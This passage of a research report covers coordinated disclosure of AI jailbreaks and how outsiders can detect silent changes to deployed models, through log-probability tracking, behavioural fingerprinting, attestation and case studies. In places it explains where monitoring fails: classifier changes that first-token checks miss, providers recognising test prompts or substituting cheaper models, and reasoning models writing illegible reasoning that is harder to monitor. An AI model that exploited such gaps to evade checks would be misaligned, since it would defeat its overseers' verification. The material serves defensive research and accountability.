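FLARE-AI cannot produce these statistics alone because it keeps no central store of reports. This is deliberate, since attackers could steal such a store to learn about unrepaired flaws. Its design allows recipients to send back updates on a report's status, but someone would have to record the dates. CERT/CC could do so for the cases it handles. A new clearinghouse could also do it, but would need strong security and protection from its funders, since a developer that disliked what the clearinghouse published about it could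 threaten to stop paying.

### When one jailbreak works on several models

In software, responsibility for a shared flaw depends on where the faulty code is. React's maintainers repaired one library, and every site that used it could install the fix. When several companies have made the same mistake in separate programs, each must repair its own, and a coordinator tries to arrange a common publication date so that the first company to finish does not expose the others by publishing early.

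A jailbreak that works on models from several developers is like the second situation. The models have different weights and safeguards, so one developer's new classifier does not protect another's users, and each developer has to act. By contrast, companies that build products on one hosted model mostly depend on that model's developer for a fix, although they can add their own filters.

People who find a flaw affecting several AI services currently have to report it to each organisation separately, as Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A finder may also lack access to some of the models, or risk suspension by testing a jailbreak on them. Someone in a confidential bounty programme may break their agreement by telling another developer about the flaw.

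The first developer to receive a report is better placed to pass it on. Anthropic's May policy already lets the company share a bounty report's details with third parties to get a flaw addressed, but doesn't require it to. Developers could agree to send a coordinator any serious jailbreak that might work on other developers' models within a few days of receiving it. The coordinator could then ask each developer to test its own model, without revealing to competitors whose model failed first. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers now share reports with competitors, and a developer has a commercial reason not to help a rival.

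### An embargo when no complete fix exists

Publishing a software flaw after the vendor misses a disclosure deadline does some harm, but customers can disconnect the vulnerable program or block the attack another way. Most people have no such defence against a working jailbreak once it is published. Those at risk from a weapon or a cyberattack may not use the model, and only the developer can change it.

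For that reason, letting finders publish everything after a deadline would be a mistake for the most dangerous jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would instead keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let finders describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Such notices, like those Project Zero publishes for software flaws, would keep much of the pressure that a deadline puts on developers.

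The embargo would also need a definition of repair that does not require perfection. A coordinator might accept a fix once the jailbreak and a set of variations succeed less often than an agreed rate, with a lower rate for more dangerous subjects. If the developer had not reached that rate by the deadline, the coordinator would still publish the general notice and describe the repair as incomplete. For a jailbreak that works on several models, the coordinator would withhold technical details until every affected developer had had time to respond, but would still publish the general notice by a fixed date.

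Publishing milder jailbreaks requires less caution. If a technique only makes a chatbot swear, publishing it does little damage, and other researchers can learn from the details.

### Who should judge severity

The developer usually grades a jailbreak's severity itself, often against criteria the finder cannot see. It knows its system best, but a low grade saves it money and embarrassment. The finder has the opposite incentive, because a high grade brings a larger reward and more attention. In FAR.AI's experience, developers listen to its reports but dispute their severity and set the repair timetable alone.

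The severity of a jailbreak is harder for outsiders to check than that of a software flaw. They may need the secret prompt, an account that the developer will not suspend, and an expert who can tell whether an answer about a pathogen would work. Few independent organisations have all three, although government bodies such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute come close.

Anthropic has invited outside criticism of its draft severity scale, but a common scale would not settle factual disputes like the one over Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting a finder appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and published statistics would include how many times this happened.

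An appeal need not delay the repair. The developer could grade the report within a day or two and start work, and the independent expert could review the grade afterwards for the bounty and the public record. If the expert raised the grade, the developer would have to meet the higher grade's shorter deadline, counted from the date of the original report, so it would gain no time by grading the report too low.

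## Whether outsiders can tell that a deployed model has changed

A developer that says it has fixed a jailbreak may be the only party able to confirm the fix. Outsiders can read what the developer publishes about the current system, or test the system and compare its answers with earlier ones. Both methods require them to know which version they are using.

### From a safety report to the system in service

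Developers usually publish safety tests of a model, but people use a larger system that also includes instructions, filters and routing rules. The 2026 audit *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examined whether an outsider could use public documentation to connect the tested model to the system people use. It covered 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them.

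The audit's criterion is a chain of custody, like the record showing that an item produced in court is the one the police collected. For an AI system the chain has three links:

- The safety report names the exact version that the developer tested.
- The API, the interface through which other programs use the model, returns an identifier for the version that answered.
- The provider explains which changes lead it to repeat its safety tests or narrow its earlier claims.

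None of the 13 providers publicly met the full criterion. Some may keep such records privately or show them to government testers, so the result measures what outsiders can check, not how carefully companies track their own versions. Even testers with privileged access cannot always verify a change. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could not verify OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.5.

The audit also included four small experiments, all of which found variation in behaviour. One concerned answers that steer the user away from a harmful request without refusing it, which a simple count of refusals would miss. Another compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve a model), and a third compared languages within a single deployment. In the fourth, the researchers repeated fixed questions for 30 days, using settings meant to make the answers repeatable.

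Only the 30-day experiment is directly relevant to silent updates, because a model can answer differently in two languages without having been changed. Even then, the same model can give slightly different answers on different hardware, so variation over 30 days does not prove an update, and the audit does not attribute it to any particular cause.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, reviewed nine developers and seven hosts separately and counted individual practices.

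| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes safety measurements with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documents names that customers can pin to one version | 5 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact tested version in a safety report | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
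| States which dated version its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |

One person assigned the scores and a colleague checked the evidence, so a second scorer might change some of the middle figures. The zeros are less likely to change because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples to them.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers who use the API call a dated version such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't identify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest to meeting the standard by naming a fixed version in its report on Claude Opus 4.7, although some of the figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. Outsiders also have to trust that Anthropic's servers run the version it named.

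Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a hash calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can test the same version again months later.

### What a fixed model name leaves free to change

A snapshot is a model version meant to stay fixed, while an alias is a name that the provider can point at newer versions. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat, for example, went through ten documented releases in 19 months. Customers cannot always tell the two apart by name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in its model names between the two.

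Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a snapshot, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that selects each word can still change. Anthropic warns that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A larger difference came in July 2026, when Fable 5 returned with unchanged weights but a stricter classifier, which would have affected even customers who had pinned the model.

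*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) compared the documents of five developers and one host. Four of the six offered pinned model names, but only Anthropic promised without restriction that the model itself would stay the same. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. No contract guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes.

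A provider's own chatbot has a further layer, the system prompt, which can change while the model's name stays the same. Even when prompts are published, as Grok's are, readers cannot confirm that they are the ones in use. Usage policies apply to a whole service, not to one version of a model. The responses users get can also depend on which service they use to reach the model. For instance, Microsoft's Azure cloud adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not have that filter.

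Developers can redirect requests to a different model even when the requested name includes a version number. On 8 October 2026, Google's changelog recorded that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash. Customers could learn of the switch from the changelog, but Facchini found that the model's response did not reveal it.

DeepSeek redirected deepseek-v4-flash to a newer model on 19 September 2026 without an announcement, but its API returned the name deepseek-flash with each answer. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) identifies the change from this name and excludes later measurements from its analysis. Every evaluator should record the returned name because doing so is easy, but it reveals only what the provider chooses to put there.

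### Asking the same questions again

The simplest outside test is to ask a model the same questions at different times and compare the scores. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. Their study made many people aware that a model could change greatly while keeping the same name, and later work on detection often builds on it.

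Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, object that the versions in that study were explicitly different. The study therefore shows that GPT-4's behaviour changed between releases, but not that a supposedly fixed release changed. Scores can also mislead, because a program that runs the whole answer will mark working code wrong if the model starts adding explanations around it.

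Running a broad test frequently is also expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is little for a company, but outsiders would need to monitor hundreds of models.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper signal in the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible token before picking one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text, and these values can change before the text visibly does.

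Suppose an update lowers the chance that a model begins its answer with "The" from 40% to 38%. Someone who sees only the text would need about 9,300 answers from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With access to the log-probability, they could detect its fall from −0.92 to −0.97 from a few readings, if the readings were steady enough.

Real readings fluctuate, because servers process requests in different groups and on different machines. The method allows for this:

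1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. Repeat this many times in each of two periods, and average each token's log-probability within each period.
3. Find the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring its sign. The mean of these differences is the test score.
4. Shuffle the readings between the two periods at random, many times, and recalculate the score. If shuffling rarely gives a score as high as the real one, the system has probably changed.

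To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by training it further on one to 512 examples, adding random noise or removing some of its weights. They then tested the method on pairs of models, some identical and some altered. It scored an altered pair higher than an identical pair 91.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 87.8% for repeating 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for an established way of comparing written answers.

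The method could detect a single step of ordinary further training. It was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a kind of training that takes less compute and changes the weights much less. The five models tested were small, with at most 8 billion weights, so the method's sensitivity to changes in the largest commercial models is less certain.

At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used for GPT-4.1, taking one reading an hour costs about 14 cents a year. The algebra test would cost $332 a year, and the comparison of written answers would cost $146. The low price let them check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months.

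Hourly tests of 189 unchanged endpoints would produce more than 200 false alarms a day at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers therefore counted a change only if the score was high in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. The rate of false alarms is unknown, because no outsider had a list of the real changes. When the researchers asked four of the providers, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

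The monitoring found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some evidence that the weights were stable but only weak evidence that the safeguards were. A safety classifier is unlikely to affect the first token of a reply to "x", so a provider could tighten it considerably without the monitoring detecting the change. Many of the most important repairs after misuse are of this kind, and detecting them requires prompts close to the boundary of what the classifier blocks.

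The method also requires access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, returned them. Providers can make the method harder to use, too. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output sent through OpenRouter, though not those sent through OpenAI's own API.

### Comparing ordinary answers

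*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that needs only the access any paying developer has. The system sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then measures how much the answers as a whole differ from an earlier collection.

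The system adds up evidence over successive checks and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The statistical method is designed for repeated checking, so testing every few hours does not by itself make a false alarm inevitable. After an alarm, the latest answers become the new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor on models they controlled. They switched to another model family, upgraded the version, changed the serving software, stored the weights at lower precision, and lowered the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 0.7 to 0.6. The monitor detected each of the first four changes at the next hourly check, but took 18 checks to detect the temperature change. It raised one alarm for each change and no others, but so few trials cannot show that false alarms would be rare over months of use.

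Each check costs far more than a single log-probability reading. If every request used ten tokens and every answer five, a check would cost about 7 cents at the same GPT-4.1 prices, or about $160 a year at six checks a day. A business that relies on one model could afford that, but watching hundreds of models would be expensive for a volunteer.

In a rare confirmed case, live monitoring detected a change in December 2025 at Parasail, a hosting company. Parasail's staff said they had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, so the alarm was correct even though nobody had patched the model's behaviour. At another host, DeepInfra, almost every check of the model Kimi K2 in November 2025 set off an alarm, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, was completely stable. A real safety update would be hard to pick out on an endpoint as unsteady as DeepInfra's.

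### Identifiers and proofs from the provider

OpenAI has offered a more direct signal. Its older API returns a code with each answer, called system_fingerprint, that is meant to identify the configuration that produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 for *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. They sent the same prompt with the same settings from one account, so differences in the codes should have come from OpenAI's side.

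The four dated snapshots that Ristea and Mavroudis tested each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. In each snapshot, the most common code appeared in at most 18.8% of answers, so two random answers from the same snapshot would have different codes more than 80% of the time. Treating every new code as a model change would therefore produce constant false alarms. The codes may well reflect harmless differences between servers, and Ristea and Mavroudis did not measure whether behaviour changed with them. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer API.

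Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a stronger alternative called attestation. The provider runs the model inside a protected part of the hardware, which records the weights and configuration at startup and signs each answer with a key tied to that record. Changing any recorded component changes the signed record, so an outsider could confirm that an answer came from the tested system without seeing its weights.

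Attestation would also reveal a change that the provider wanted to hide. Outside testing is weaker against such a provider, which could recognise the test prompts and keep its answers to them the same. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model, and that customers who see only inputs and outputs would find this hard to detect. But attestation needs the provider's cooperation, suitable hardware and key-management systems that do not yet exist at commercial scale for AI. It also fails if the provider controls the whole attestation process.

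### When Anthropic's servers made Claude worse

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. Some answers contained odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic later traced the problems to three separate faults in its servers, which InfoQ (2025) describes:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for longer conversations. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them.
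- A wrong setting corrupted some output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A fault in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips interfered with the choice of tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

According to an unofficial summary, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the routing error began on 5 August, when it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and a change on 29 August in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much worse. Anthropic announced on 12 September, in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put mitigations in place. If the summary's date is right, this announcement came 38 days after the first fault began.

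Anthropic's own evaluations did not show the decline. The explanation that Willison quotes in *Anthropic* gives one reason, which is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If an agent writes a faulty line of code and then corrects it, a test that checks only the finished program records a success, but a user watching it work would see the mistake and the wasted time.

The effect may also have been too small for a test to detect. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about eight questions in a 1,000-question test would go to the wrong servers. If half of those answers failed as a result, the score would fall by 0.4 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves a score of around 80% on such a test by more than a percentage point.

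The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Those rules protect users, and faster repairs would not justify loosening them for every complaint. A button that lets users submit bad answers gives engineers some of the evidence they need without loosening the rules.

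Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes made in March and April. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning and told users so in the product. It then introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Finally, it added a line to the system prompt limiting final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

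Anthropic had tested the new prompt line for several weeks without finding a problem. After complaints, it ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the line four days after releasing it. The API was unaffected, so an outsider monitoring it would not have detected that Claude Code's users were getting worse results.

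In both years, users noticed the decline before Anthropic could explain it. But they needed Anthropic to find the cause, because only its engineers could inspect the servers and remove lines one at a time.

### Detecting a change without knowing its cause

An invented example shows how much outsiders can learn from testing. An evaluator sends a chatbot 100 harmful prompts in May and gets 30 unsafe answers. In June, the same prompts produce 12 unsafe answers.

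The fall is 18 percentage points. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100), or about 0.056. Dividing 0.18 by 0.056 gives a z score of about 3.2. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 500 comparisons, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the system changed.

The total number of unsafe answers doesn't show how the model changed. Suppose 40 of 100 prompts use a technique that someone had reported to the developer. Three different repairs could each lead to 12 unsafe answers.

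| | Reported technique (40 prompts) | Other prompts (60) | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| June, after a narrow patch | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| June, after a broader classifier | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| June, after a switch to another model | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The type of fix matters to users because a narrow patch leaves other attacks as effective as before, while a broader classifier or another model may also change answers to harmless requests.

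Separating the two groups of prompts helps, but this test is too small to rely on. A fall from eight unsafe answers to three among the other 60 prompts could easily be chance (z ≈ 1.6). The evaluator would need about 185 such prompts on each date for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. Even then, the classifier and the new model would look almost the same to the evaluator.

An evaluator could narrow the possibilities by comparing the model's log-probabilities on harmless questions with earlier results. If they were the same, a new model would be unlikely and a classifier more plausible. If they had changed, the developer might have replaced the model, edited a hidden prompt or changed hardware. If the developer had also added a classifier that week, the evaluator could detect one of these other changes and wrongly credit it with an improvement the classifier caused.

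In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini asked the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 to decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. Each round had 5,400 requests, and the prompts were exactly the same in both. The overall pattern of nine effects differed between the rounds by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005), but no single effect had clearly changed in the stricter analysis, which allows for differences between individual names.

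The result suggests that something behind the fixed name had changed, but Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had altered how it served the model or replaced the model itself. The 2025 round also did not save the model name that the API returned. In a shorter comparison, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities grew stronger within five weeks. Anthropic's documents allow for infrastructure changes, but none recorded a change in that period.

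Asking a model to explain itself does not reliably show whether it has changed. *The name is not the model* tested the same model through two access routes. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule, although the researchers' prompt contained no such rule. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer may have added it, and the user could not tell which.

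Providers could close much of this gap. Facchini recommends labeling every response with the model version that produced it. Abraham and Bucknall want providers to log changes to prompts, classifiers, routing and other components within a fixed period. In the invented example, a log entry showing that the developer had updated a classifier in early June but had not changed the weights would help outsiders identify the most likely cause.

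Outsiders would still need permission to check such entries. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it, usually through broad bans on using the service to compete. They propose legal protection for good-faith, public-interest testing if testers publish their methods and notify the provider.

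## What unannounced changes do to published research

Academic papers often depend on models that their authors do not control. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) report in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* that about 78 of the roughly 425 papers at ICSE 2024, a leading software engineering conference, ran experiments with language models. If a provider changes a model after an experiment, a team that later tries to repeat the experiment will be testing a different system, perhaps without knowing it.

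The best-documented case of this concerns a classifier that researchers used to measure other models.

### Perspective API and the rescored benchmark

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. It was free and fast, and it became the standard tool. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used it on their own models, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

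Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time. It had good reason to, because slurs change and an early version had rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. But users could not stay on an old version, and Jigsaw told them it could not announce every update.

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old text with the current classifier. Because the text was identical, any difference in scores came from the classifier. They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of about 100,000 prompts that its creators had scored before September 2020. By February 2023, the number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic", had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts had moved below the threshold,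 and only 232 had moved above it.

Many of the reclassified prompts contained words such as "black", "white" and "sex", so the newer classifier may well have been better. Even an improvement, though, would spoil a comparison over time as much as a fault would.

The researchers then examined HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models on many tasks. In its toxicity test, each model writes five continuations for each of the same 1,000 prompts, and Perspective scores them. HELM's maintainers had added models over about six months and kept each one's original scores, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved continuations of all 37 models. The table shows four of these models, where rank 1 is the least toxic.

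| Model | Toxic share, original | Toxic share, rescored | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 32 | 27 |
| Anthropic's model | 9.3% | 9.5% | 26 | 31 |
| Microsoft TNLGv2 7B | 9.6% | 9.6% | 30 | 32 |

The toxic share changed for only 13 models, but there were 24 rank changes, because a model's rank can change when other models' scores do. Microsoft's model fell two places even though its score stayed the same. The least toxic models, several of them from Cohere, where the researchers worked, stayed near the top. Someone using HELM to pick a safe model would still have chosen sensibly, but anyone who cited it to show that text-curie-001 was among the three most toxic models would have been wrong under the newer classifier.

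Some comparisons between methods of making models less toxic also changed. In 2022, the developers of one method, UDDIA, scored its output and compared the results with older scores that other researchers had published for rival methods. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything with one version of the classifier. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity, which averages the worst of 25 continuations for each prompt, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication. But relative to the other methods, UDDIA looked more toxic on this measure than it had in the published comparison, and an older method called DAPT looked less toxic. Part of the published gap between the two methods therefore came from the classifier, though this doesn't show that UDDIA is ineffective.

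Jigsaw plans to close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After the closure, nobody will be able to score new models on the same scale as those already in a Perspective-based benchmark, or repeat the rescoring that exposed the problem in 2023.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Developers can compare a replacement with this archive, but researchers can't use it to score new text or to reconstruct the classifier's earlier versions, because it holds only one set of scores, collected near the end. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the versions so that researchers can run them. They also warn that an obvious substitute, OpenAI's free moderation service, has the same weakness, since users reach it through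 an alias, omni-moderation-latest.

### Ordinary randomness

Perspective's scores changed because Jigsaw retrained it. A study that uses a language model may fail to replicate for other reasons, the most common probably being that the model can give different answers to the same prompt.

Some of this randomness is intentional, and researchers can remove that part by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable word. Hosted models still vary, because how a server groups requests and which chip it uses can affect the order in which it adds numbers. The order matters because the server rounds as it adds. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. If two words are almost equally probable, a difference like this can change which one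 the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

Rover, Siqueira and colleagues (2026) ran 4,104 experiments with eight models and five API providers for *Same Prompt, Different Answer*. At temperature zero, they repeatedly asked the models to summarize scientific abstracts or extract facts from them. Models reached through an API reproduced their own output exactly 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run on the researchers' own machines.

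Hosting alone does not explain the gap in repeatability between the local and hosted models. The local models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, while the hosted ones included GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One hosted service, Perplexity Sonar, searches the live web before answering, so its answers could change whenever its sources did. Rover and colleagues also could not set a fixed random seed for every hosted model, because Anthropic's API does not accept one. Repeatability varied greatly among the hosted models. On extraction, DeepSeek's model matched itself 80% of the time and Claude 19%. In later experiments, a small open model hosted by Together AI was nearly as repeatable as the local ones. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports a much smaller gap, with a hosted OpenAI model giving different output about a quarter of the time and a small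 open model under a tenth.

Exact repetition is also a stricter test than most safety research needs, since a refusal counts as a refusal however it is worded. *LLM Stability* (2024) reports that models' final answers vary much less than their wording. By a standard automatic measure, Rover and colleagues' outputs were nearly always equivalent in meaning, but that measure can miss a changed number or a reversed conclusion. The researchers gave another model ten disagreements about the health effects of air pollution, and it classified five as real contradictions. They had picked cases that disagreed, so the result doesn't mean that half of all answers are unreliable.

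Setting the temperature to zero may have no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that OpenAI's API rejects the setting for reasoning models, while the same call succeeds through the routing service OpenRouter. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the setting does nothing for its reasoning model. A researcher could therefore report in good faith that an experiment used temperature zero when the setting had no effect.

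### Different hosts for the same model

Anyone can host an open-weight model, and hosts run it on different hardware and software. Some also store the weights at lower precision to save money. OpenRouter sends each request to one of many hosts, and the host can change between requests unless the researcher specifies one.

In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight open models classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. They sent each sentence 100 times through OpenRouter, which used 33 hosts, and collected about a million classifications. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label every time. The task was perfectly repeatable at temperature zero on the researchers' own hardware.

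The 26% figure may make the labels seem less consistent than they are, because a single differing label in 100 disqualifies a sentence. If each classification had an independent 1.3% chance of differing from the usual one, only about 27% of sentences (0.987¹⁰⁰) would get 100 identical labels. The real deviations probably cluster in ambiguous sentences. A bigger problem for researchers is that for five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts, so using a single host throughout would have removed less than half of it.

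Poor model hosting has already distorted the results of a safety paper. Arun Jose reported at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 that reasoning models sometimes write out their reasoning in illegible text, which would make them harder to monitor. In April 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared hosts and found that legibility depended heavily on the host. Jose conceded that "my results were contaminated by bad inference setups" and that the evidence did not support some of the paper's claims. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider might invalidate your...*, describes the case and adds that a larger sample may not fix the problem. OpenRouter does not assign requests to hosts purely at random, so a baseline test on Monday and the main experiment on Tuesday could go to hosts of different quality, which would make the experiment appear to have worked.

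### Telling an update from noise

The studies by Rover and colleagues and by Higton and colleagues are useful here mainly because they show how much a model's answers can vary when nobody has meant to change anything. Neither study followed a deliberate change to a model or tested refusals or safeguards. Their results do not show how often providers apply behavioural patches, or how many published findings a patch has made obsolete.

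| Cause of a different result | Does repeating the test help? | Does running a saved copy help? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in serving | Yes, the average becomes more precise | Mostly, on the same hardware |
| A different host | Not reliably | Yes |
| A deliberate update | No, unless someone tested before it | Yes |

A behavioural patch can change a model's true failure rate. Researchers can then estimate the old rate only from evidence collected before the patch, however many tests they run afterwards.

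### Which threats open weights remove

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) set out the general case against closed models, meaning hosted systems that take in text and return text by a hidden procedure, in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They describe three ways such a model can undermine a conclusion.

The versioning problem is that a result applies only to the version tested, which the provider may change or retire. For example, neither version of GPT-3.5 tested in the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT's behaviour over time is still available. The credit assignment problem is that a hosted system includes hidden instructions, filters and other components, so a researcher can't tell whether a good or bad answer came from the language model. The information restriction problem is that a researcher usually sees only the chosen answer, not the probabilities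 of the alternatives. It may matter more whether the model gives a sensible answer a higher probability than an absurd one.

With open weights, a researcher can keep a fixed copy of the model, run it without anyone else's filters, and read its probabilities and internal calculations. This largely solves the three problems for the model itself. But open weights do not reveal the training data, so the researcher can't rule out that the model has already seen the test questions. Results may also differ between laboratories. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the type and number of chips and the number of questions processed together, even though the model always chose the most probable word.

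Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating, comparing or explaining language models, and that reviewers may reject papers that use them without justification. This is reasonable for claims about language models in general, but less so for claims about whether a product is safe. The product's filters are part of what the researcher wants to test, so testing an open model without them can't show whether the product is safe. Michaelov and colleagues accept this exception for studies of harm from deployed systems. They also accept that a closed model can supply an existence proof, since a dangerous answer from a chatbot shows that it was capable of giving one, whatever the provider changed afterwards.

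Elephant in the Lab's *The Invisible Orchestrator* argues that providers adjust models so continuously that a paper's methodology is obsolete on publication. This claim is too strong, since monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues found no sign that OpenAI had changed its models' weights. An accurate finding about how a system behaved when it was tested also remains accurate after the system changes.

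### Safety findings that a repair makes out of date

In safety research, the provider often changes the system because of the finding. Under coordinated disclosure, the attack should no longer work by the time readers learn of it. Radware published its account of the Deep Research leak about six weeks after OpenAI fixed it. This was better for users, but another team trying the same attack that autumn should have failed. From the failure alone, the team could not have known whether OpenAI had repaired the flaw or Radware had made a mistake. OpenAI's confirmation resolved that question, but after a silent update nobody outside the company has such a confirmation.

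Unannounced changes distort comparisons between developers most. Suppose a team tests two companies' models in March and each gives unsafe answers to 40% of the prompts. The team reports the results to both companies, and one patches its model in April and the other in August. A second team repeating the test in June finds the first model much safer. That finding is correct and useful for anyone choosing a chatbot that month, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the first company trains safer models or that the March result was wrong.

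A replication should test both the reported prompts and new variations, because a repair may work much better on the reported ones. If the reported prompts no longer get past the model's safeguards but new variations do, the developer has probably fixed those examples and left much of the weakness.

### Logs, saved answers and dated claims

The easiest remedy is to keep good records. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) logged the model version that the API returned on each call, the host where there was one, and the access route. Such a log can rule out some explanations when results differ. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment and confirmed from its log that the alias gpt-4o still pointed to the snapshot used in the original study, so a newer snapshot could not explain any difference.

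Rover and colleagues found that a detailed record of each run, including a hash of the answer, took about 4 kilobytes and 25 milliseconds. Researchers therefore have little reason not to keep one, although it will usually lack the version of the safety classifier and the hidden instructions, because providers do not normally return them.

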